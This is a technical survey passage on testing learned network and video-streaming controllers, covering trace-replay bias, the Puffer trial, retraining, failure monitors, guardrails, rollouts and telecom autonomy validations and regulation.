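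### Replayed traces contain the old controller's choices

A video player measures throughput by dividing a chunk's size by its download time. The result depends on the chunk's size as well as the link, because TCP needs time to speed up. Suppose a link can carry 16 Mbps and each download effectively loses half a second to this delay. The player then measures 8 Mbps for an 8 Mb chunk, which takes 1 s, and 12.8 Mbps for a 32 Mb chunk, which takes 2.5 s.

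Now suppose a cautious algorithm chose the small chunk, and an engineer replays its trace to test a bolder algorithm that would have chosen the large one. The usual simulation updates the seconds of stored video, $b_t$, with

$$b_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\ b_t - \frac{s_t}{\hat{c}_t}\right) + T,$$

where $s_t$ is the chunk's size, $\hat{c}_t$ is the recorded throughput and $T$ is the chunk's playing time. At the recorded 8 Mbps, the large chunk would take 4 s. If the player has 3 s of video stored, the simulation predicts a one-second freeze that would not have happened on the real link.

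This method mistakenly assumes that a new algorithm's decisions would have left the trace unchanged, which Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) call the exogenous trace assumption in *CausalSim*. They checked it with ten months of Puffer data, covering more than 230,000 streaming sessions. They hid the results for BBA, a simple algorithm that chooses video quality based on how much video is stored, and tried to predict them by running BBA on traces from another algorithm. The predicted amounts of stored video resembled the other algorithm's results more than BBA's actual results. A neural network trained to predict download times from the same data made a similar mistake, so a more flexible model didn't remove the bias.

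CausalSim treats the recorded throughput $m_t$ as the joint result of the algorithm's action $a_t$ and hidden conditions $u_t$, such as the capacity of the bottleneck:

$$m_t = \mathcal{F}_{trace}(a_t, u_t).$$

CausalSim separates the two by relying on Puffer's random assignment of algorithms. On average, the people watching with each algorithm have the same mix of links, so the hidden conditions that CausalSim infers should have the same distribution for every algorithm. It then keeps those conditions, substitutes the new algorithm's actions and calculates the throughput that would have resulted.

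Its predictions of stall rates were wrong by at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for the neural network. Alomar and colleagues also used it to tune the BOLA1 algorithm. Ordinary replay predicted that the tuned version would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, but on real connections it stalled 0.7 times as much. An engineer who trusted the replay would have rejected a real improvement, and the same error in the other direction could let a bad controller pass.

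CausalSim needs data from a randomised live trial, so it extends live testing rather than replacing it. It also assumes that the algorithm doesn't affect the hidden conditions, which is reasonable for one viewer's choice of video quality but less so for a congestion controller, since other senders on the link may slow down when it speeds up. An emulator avoids part of this problem because it produces queues and losses during the run. But a trace of what one sender obtained on a shared link still reflects the other senders' reactions to that sender.

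### The Puffer trial

Between January 2019 and February 2020, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users, who didn't know which algorithm they had been assigned. For their main comparison of five algorithms, Yan and colleagues used 13.1 years of video in total, from about eight months of this period.

| Algorithm | How it decides | Time stalled | Average picture quality (dB, higher is better) |
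|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC | Hand-written planning with cautious predictions | 0.12% | 16.01 |
| Fugu | Hand-written planning with a learned predictor | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| Pensieve | Learned policy | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| BBA | Simple rule based on stored video | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| MPC | Hand-written planning | 0.22% | 16.61 |

Although each algorithm had at least 2.5 years of video, the 95% confidence interval on its stall rate still extended 13% to 21% either side of the average, mainly because stalls are rare. Only 4% of the streams in the main comparison had any, so a few bad connections could noticeably change an algorithm's result. Pensieve's stall rate was about 11% lower than BBA's, a difference smaller than these margins, and BBA delivered better picture quality.

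Yan and colleagues calculate that reliably separating two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of video. Their intervals suggest that this is optimistic, because if the two stall rates each have a margin of 15%, the difference between them has a margin of about 21%. Halving a margin takes four times as much data.

Whether these amounts are practical depends on the size of the service. Puffer had about 60 streams running at any time and needed 12 days to collect two years of video. Yan and colleagues understand that YouTube has more than 60 million, enough to produce the same amount in about a second. At that scale, chance matters much less than whether the comparison is fair and representative.

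The trial also shows how misleading an emulator can be. Yan and colleagues used recorded broadband traces to recreate the kind of emulated test in which Pensieve had originally done well. Pensieve again had the fewest stalls in the emulator, but not on real connections. They also trained a version of Fugu entirely in the emulator, and on real connections it performed far worse than every other algorithm, including the normal Fugu.

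Unrepresentative traces explain only part of the gap. When Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on traces from Puffer itself, it improved but remained significantly worse than BBA. They suggest that throughput traces leave out changes in round-trip time, competing traffic and the effect of chunk size on throughput. Emulation reduces random error because every algorithm faces the same conditions, but running more emulated tests can't correct for conditions missing from the traces.

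Live results also apply less widely than they may seem to. Puffer sent all its video from one university server, and Yan and colleagues don't know how well their findings would carry over to a server elsewhere.

### When the network changes

All these figures describe a particular combination of controller, surrounding software and operational profile. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) distinguishes two ways the conditions can change. Covariate shift means new traffic patterns appear or familiar ones become more or less common, as when people start streaming over satellite links. Concept drift means the network begins to respond differently, for example after someone deploys a new congestion controller.

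If familiar patterns only become more common, a tester may be able to correct an old result without new tests. For example, if the bandwidth dip in the earlier example becomes ten times as common, its contribution to the failure rate rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. After concept drift, however, the share of dips in which the controller fails may no longer be 20%, and only new tests can measure the new rate. Dietmüller and colleagues point out that such changes are hard to detect.

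Old results can remain valid for some time. Yan and colleagues compared the current version of Fugu, retrained daily, with versions up to 11 months old and found no benefit from the daily retraining across 10.7 years of video. They did not treat this as a guarantee, because a single user on an unfamiliar network might later expose a weakness.

### When the controller changes

Retraining can invalidate a test because it changes the weights that produced the tested behaviour. Dietmüller and colleagues report that retraining a controller daily on Puffer for almost 900 days reduced stalled time by only 4.17% on average, compared with a version that was never retrained. In some months the retrained controller had half as much stalled time as the fixed one, and in others it had twice as much. A result from one month was therefore a poor guide to the next, even though the training method stayed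 the same.

Dietmüller and colleagues blame the random selection of training data, which picks thousands of similar, ordinary sessions and few unusual ones. Their alternative, Memento, estimates how densely the data is clustered and discards mostly from the densest areas. It retrains the model only when new data noticeably widens the range covered. In nine months on Puffer, it retrained seven times and stalled 14% less than the fixed version. Judging by the margins in the earlier trial, that difference is not far above the noise for 10 years of video.

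Retraining less often also leaves time for testing. Running 30,000 clean hours of tests on 100 test beds takes 12.5 days. That is too long for a controller that changes every day, but it would fit between Memento's retrainings, which were about 39 days apart on average. Operators might also use Memento's signal that the data has changed to decide when to repeat old tests, even if the controller stays the same.

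A smaller set of fixed tests can catch large regressions more quickly. Kang and colleagues kept their 1,000 random configurations to check whether repairing a policy had introduced new failures. But all 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing a new fault that affects one configuration in 1,000. The tests also become less informative if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes, because they are then fitting the policy to those tests.

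Testing retrained versions until one passes also weakens the evidence from a pass, even if each version gets fresh tests. Suppose every version fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 runs, just missing the target. Each still has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If an operator tests up to 20 versions and deploys the first that passes, there is a 64% chance that one of them will be deployed.

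Updates to other software also count as changes, because a test covers the whole loop. These updates can remove failures as well as add them. For example, a newer kernel apparently removed the Linux receiver bug that AdvNet had triggered.

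## How are test results used before and after deployment?

Before deployment, developers can retrain a controller on the conditions that made it fail. After deployment, operators can use monitors, limits and gradual rollouts to contain the remaining failures. Retraining helps the controller handle those conditions, but it may also introduce new faults that the old tests don't catch.

### Retraining Orca on damaging traces

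Chen and colleagues retrained Orca, one of the two learned congestion controllers in their CCLab tests, on traces built by their adversary. They started from the already trained controller and left its reward unchanged. Each new trace in training had a 20% chance of being adversarial.

| Test traces | Utilisation, before / after | Average queueing delay, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial trace | 85.49% / 91.66% | 61.5 / 57.8 ms |
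| Random traces | 95.58% / 94.65% | 12.7 / 12.9 ms |
| Simulated traces | 94.11% / 95.12% | 14.2 / 21.0 ms |
| Mobile-network traces | 83.21% / 83.89% | 29.4 / 30.1 ms |

Orca's utilisation rose by 6 percentage points on the adversarial trace, overtaking Canopy's, and changed by about 1 point or less on the other traces. Chen and colleagues call the increase in delay on ordinary traces moderate, but delay on the simulated ones rose by 48%.

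The outcome depended heavily on the share of adversarial traces used in retraining. With a 10% share, the retrained controller did worse than the original on both the adversarial trace (80.1%) and random traces (82.3%). With an 80% share, it used 90.4% of the link on the adversarial trace but only 33.7% on random ones. The researchers chose 20% after comparing these results. The paper also gives a second, lower figure for the 20% version's utilisation on random traces, 90.82%. If the lower figure is right, retraining reduced utilisation on random traces by nearly 5 points.

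The "before" figures match those from the earlier experiment exactly, so the retest apparently used a trace built against the original Orca. Passing an old test is weak evidence of a repair because retraining can replace one weakness with another. For example, if a controller floods the queue when bandwidth drops sharply, retraining might make it more cautious after every drop. It would then handle the old trace well but leave the link idle when bandwidth returns a second later. Only a new search against the retrained controller is likely to find the second problem.

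Chen and colleagues report neither such a search nor a retest on the trace built against Illinois, on which the original Orca had its lowest utilisation. Their result therefore shows that Orca learned to handle one damaging trace better, but not that its worst case improved.

### Repairs that break something else

Kang and colleagues ran a new search after each repair in their fuzzing benchmark, although the policy controlled a simulated walking robot, not a network. They followed a procedure from the original MDPFuzz study, in which Pang and colleagues reported that repair made policies more robust without reducing their accuracy.

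The researchers ran each fuzzer for 12 hours to collect crashes, then stored 10,000 steps from its crashing runs and 90,000 from normal ones. To repair the policy, they sampled each crash step ten times as often as each normal step during training, so about 53% of the training examples were crash steps. They then fuzzed the repaired policy for another 12 hours, both with the fuzzer that had found the crashes and with the other five methods. They also reran 1,000 fixed random tests, 16 of which the original policy had failed.

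| Source of the training crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change in crashes found by MDPFuzz | Change in crashes found by random testing | Fixed tests failed after repair | Of these, passed before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −24% | −8% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −20% | −11% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +26% | +48% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14% | +15% | +28% | 13 | 11 |
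| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −7% | −18% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +31% | +15% | 19 | 15 |

The repair based on QDFuzz's crashes was the best of the six when each was tested with its own fuzzer. But MDPFuzz found 31% more crashes in that repaired policy than in the original. Tests of a repaired policy should therefore include at least one method that didn't supply the training data. SeqDivFuzz's crashes produced the only repaired policy in which all six methods found fewer crashes than in the original, with reductions of 2% to 80%. Kang and colleagues think this is because SeqDivFuzz discards similar runs, which leaves a more varied set to learn from.

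On the fixed tests, all six repairs mostly replaced old failures with new ones. After the repair based on MDPFuzz's crashes, for example, the policy failed only 4 of the 16 tests it had originally failed, but it also failed 9 that it had originally passed. The total fell from 16 to 13, a difference small enough to be chance. If Orca's retraining also replaced old failures with new ones, a retest on a single old trace would be very unlikely to reveal the new failures.

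### Why a 95% accurate monitor can be mostly wrong

Failing runs can also be used to train a monitor, a program that watches a controller and predicts whether it is about to fail. Kang and colleagues trained monitors on the last 25 steps before each of the robot's falls and on 25-step stretches of successful runs. Most of the monitors' accuracies were above 95%, even on crashes found by a different fuzzer, and the lowest was 93.2%. However, crashes made up 30% of the data, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 70% accurate.

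Failures in a working network are much rarer. Suppose that 1% of runs fail and that a monitor detects 95% of failures and correctly clears 95% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs, it raises 95 correct alarms for the 100 failures and 495 false alarms for the 9,900 normal runs. The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.99}{0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 84\%.$$

These numbers are close to the benchmark's worst case for false alarms, a monitor with 95.0% accuracy that raised an alarm in 5.16% of normal runs. Most of the other monitors raised false alarms in less than 1% of normal runs, but some of these missed many crashes. One had a false-alarm rate of only 0.24% and an accuracy of 93.2%. Crashes made up 30% of the test data, so it must have missed about 22% of them. If 1% of runs failed, only about a quarter of its alarms would be false, but it would miss more than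 a fifth of the failures.

Fast loops make false alarms more frequent. A congestion controller that acts every 10 ms completes 14,400 separate 25-step stretches in an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per stretch would produce about 35 false alarms an hour. That would be far too many if each one paged an engineer, but it might be acceptable if each one only made the controller slightly more cautious for a second.

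An alarm also has to come early enough to help. The benchmark's monitors were trained on data that ended just before the fall, when it may already have been too late to save the robot. Kang and colleagues don't measure how much warning the monitors gave. Even a few tenths of a second can matter, as on the link that dropped from 50 to 10 Mbps.

### Limits on what a controller can do

A guardrail is a separate mechanism that limits, blocks or reverses a controller's actions. The simplest kind limits the size of an action and doesn't need to predict failure. After its outage in October 2025, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove when health checks failed. Such a limit works even when the health checks are wrong, as they were in that outage, but it also delays removing servers that really have failed.

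A guardrail also has to run at the moment of the action. In the same outage, one program acted on a check that was already out of date.

For language-model agents, Bilal and colleagues describe each level of autonomy as

$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}},\ \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}},\ \mathcal{G}_k),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools with which the agent can look things up, $\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}$ is the set with which it can make changes, and $\mathcal{G}_k$ is the set of gates that it can't bypass. For example, an agent investigating a service that slowed down after an update might be free to read logs. If it proposes moving traffic elsewhere, other programs first check the change against the operator's policies and try it on a small part of the system, with conditions for automatic reversal. Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence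 for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes, which need these protections most.

TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes a working system that stopped agents when they exceeded set limits and passed the decision to a person. A team from Infosys built it at a hackathon in Dallas in October 2026 and won. Its controls covered spending and gradual changes in performance. The network was simulated, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the limits would interrupt useful work on a real one.

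### Falling back to a hand-written controller

Another response to an alarm is to hand control to a simpler program. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tried this with the video controller Pensieve in *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems*. One of their methods trains several copies of the policy and measures how much their outputs differ. A large difference suggests unfamiliar conditions, so the player switches to a simple rule based on how much video is stored.

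The fallback starts in whatever state the learned controller has left the network. If a monitor replaces a congestion controller half a second after the drop from 50 to 10 Mbps, the new controller starts with a 2-second queue. A delay-based controller such as Vegas might then cut its rate too far. Hand-written controllers also have faults, such as BBR's permanent stall, and switching repeatedly between two controllers can cause swings that neither would cause alone. Testers therefore need to run the search on the learned controller, monitor and fallback together.

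### Shadow running, limited rollout and rollback

In shadow running, a new controller receives live measurements and calculates its actions, but the old controller stays in charge, so no users are put at risk. However, the new controller's actions never affect the measurements it receives. If delay is high, for example, a new congestion controller might output a command to halve its rate. The command is not applied, so delay stays high and the controller outputs the same command again, which makes it look far too cautious.

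Shadow running suits traffic engineering better because demand depends less on the chosen paths. The tests of DOTE on recorded traffic were similar, although they weren't live.

Some operators simulate an action before taking it. China Mobile Fujian (2025) describes a system that proposes several fixes for a slow mobile service (three in its example), tries them in a digital twin and applies the one with the highest score. The comparison accounts for each fix's effects only as accurately as the twin predicts them.

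A limited rollout gives the new controller real control over a small share of users. Puffer's live video trial is a documented example. Even a small share provides a lot of evidence on a large service. With a million open connections, a 1% share provides 10,000 hours of use every hour.

A small rollout of a new congestion controller can also give misleading results. In one AdvNet test, the third version of BBR got 11.6 times the throughput of a Cubic flow on the same link. If 1% of senders switched to a controller that behaved like this, their results would look excellent, mostly because they would be taking bandwidth from the other 99%. The advantage would disappear once everyone had switched, because they would be competing with each other. An operator should therefore also measure what happens to users who share links with the new controller, and repeat the comparison as more senders adopt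 it.

Rollback restores an earlier version or configuration. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, has an optional feature called a confirmed commit. The device applies a new configuration but reverts to the old one unless it receives a confirmation, by default within 10 minutes. This protects against a change that cuts off the agent's own connection, because the device reverts without further instructions. But if the agent wrongly classifies the change as successful, it will confirm the change. Rollback also can't restore a call that dropped while the new configuration was active.

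### What a Level 4 validation examines

The telecoms industry association TM Forum grades how autonomously a network runs. At Level 4, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, people still set the objective, while the system detects and analyses problems, decides what to do and does it. The system sets its own objectives only at Level 5. A grade applies to one scenario, such as fault management in the radio network, not to the operator's whole network.

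Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, has two Level 4 validations for systems built with Ericsson. The one awarded in October 2025 covers throughput management, according to Ericsson (2025). Ericsson says the system had been in use for two years and simulates possible solutions in digital twins. Two years of live use is relevant evidence, but the announcement gives no failure rate.

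TM Forum's *GB1059K Service Assurance Questionnaire*, which is probably the one used for DNB, is meant to assess the level of autonomy. The version completed by China Mobile Fujian has eight weighted questions, each with up to four possible answers. The question on decisions carries the most weight, 20%. To get full marks, a system must compare several remedies and their risks and choose one without human help. Another question, worth 10%, covers how the system applies a fix. Full marks require an automatic fallback if the fix fails. China Mobile Fujian gave itself the top answer on every question, with worked examples as support. None of the questions requires a failure rate or a search for conditions in which the system makes things worse.

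DNB's later validation, reported in TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (November 2026), covers three of five categories of radio network faults: equipment, communications and environmental problems. Voice&Data describes the validation as partial and reports DNB's claim that these categories account for 98% of everyday incidents. Covering most incidents is a sensible priority for an operator, but the remaining 2% could include some of the most damaging faults.

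TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025), which assesses fault management at another operator, Globe, shows how TM Forum checks such claims. Globe had recorded 63,054 faults in ten months, 68% of them failures of the external power supply. Its policy was to provide evidence for the most common type of fault in each of four categories, which is nearly the opposite of edge-case testing. For security, however, its example was an expired key, a fault that had not occurred in those ten months.

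The first review lowered Globe's self-assessed score from 3.41 to 3.23, partly because the evidence didn't show that the system could turn an operator's goals into targets and policies. The reviewer also wanted an example of the system comparing several ways to recover from a power failure. Both points concerned how much the system does by itself. The question on carrying out a fix was worth only 5%, and full marks required only that the system could execute instructions automatically. As with service assurance, none of the eight questions required adversarial search.

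### From autonomy to evidence of trust

TM Forum distinguishes between autonomy and reliability. Guy Lupo, who leads its work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." In October 2026, the association announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with ten founding telecoms companies. Operators will have to provide evidence of their policies, staff responsibilities, processes and technical controls. Lupo wants them to be able to reconstruct which agent made a change, why, and whether it had permission.

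In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of communications companies believed that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for this. The certification should make it easier to investigate failures and notice when performance drifts. But TelecomTV's description doesn't mention adversarial search, and good records can't show how a controller would behave in conditions it hasn't encountered.

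Some operators look for unlikely failures. Terje Jensen of the Norwegian operator Telenor told TelecomTV that AI models can test scenarios a person would dismiss as impossible. Telenor uses them to find vulnerabilities in its software, which is closer to ordinary fuzzing than to testing a controller's decisions.

### Technical standards and the EU's AI Act

3GPP, which writes the main standards for mobile networks, describes a sequence of steps for machine-learning models in its specification TS 28.105. After training, a developer tests the model on separate data. An operator can then optionally run it in an emulated network before using it in the real one. A model that performs badly at either stage is retrained. The specification standardises how to request tests and report their results, but lets the companies involved choose which difficult conditions to test.

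The O-RAN Alliance's specifications also require some training and validation before deployment. According to Polese and colleagues' overview of Open RAN, an operator may not deploy an untrained model, even one that will keep learning in the live network. However, a model can meet this requirement without being tested by adversarial search.

The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure. Providers must assess risks, test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The system must also withstand errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment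 that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Most of the controllers discussed here would probably fall outside this category. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as fire-alarm controls in a cloud computing centre. A congestion controller or a routing system is part of the network's normal operation. The operator might therefore have no duty under these rules to test it, even though its failure could cut off far more people than a faulty fire alarm would affect.
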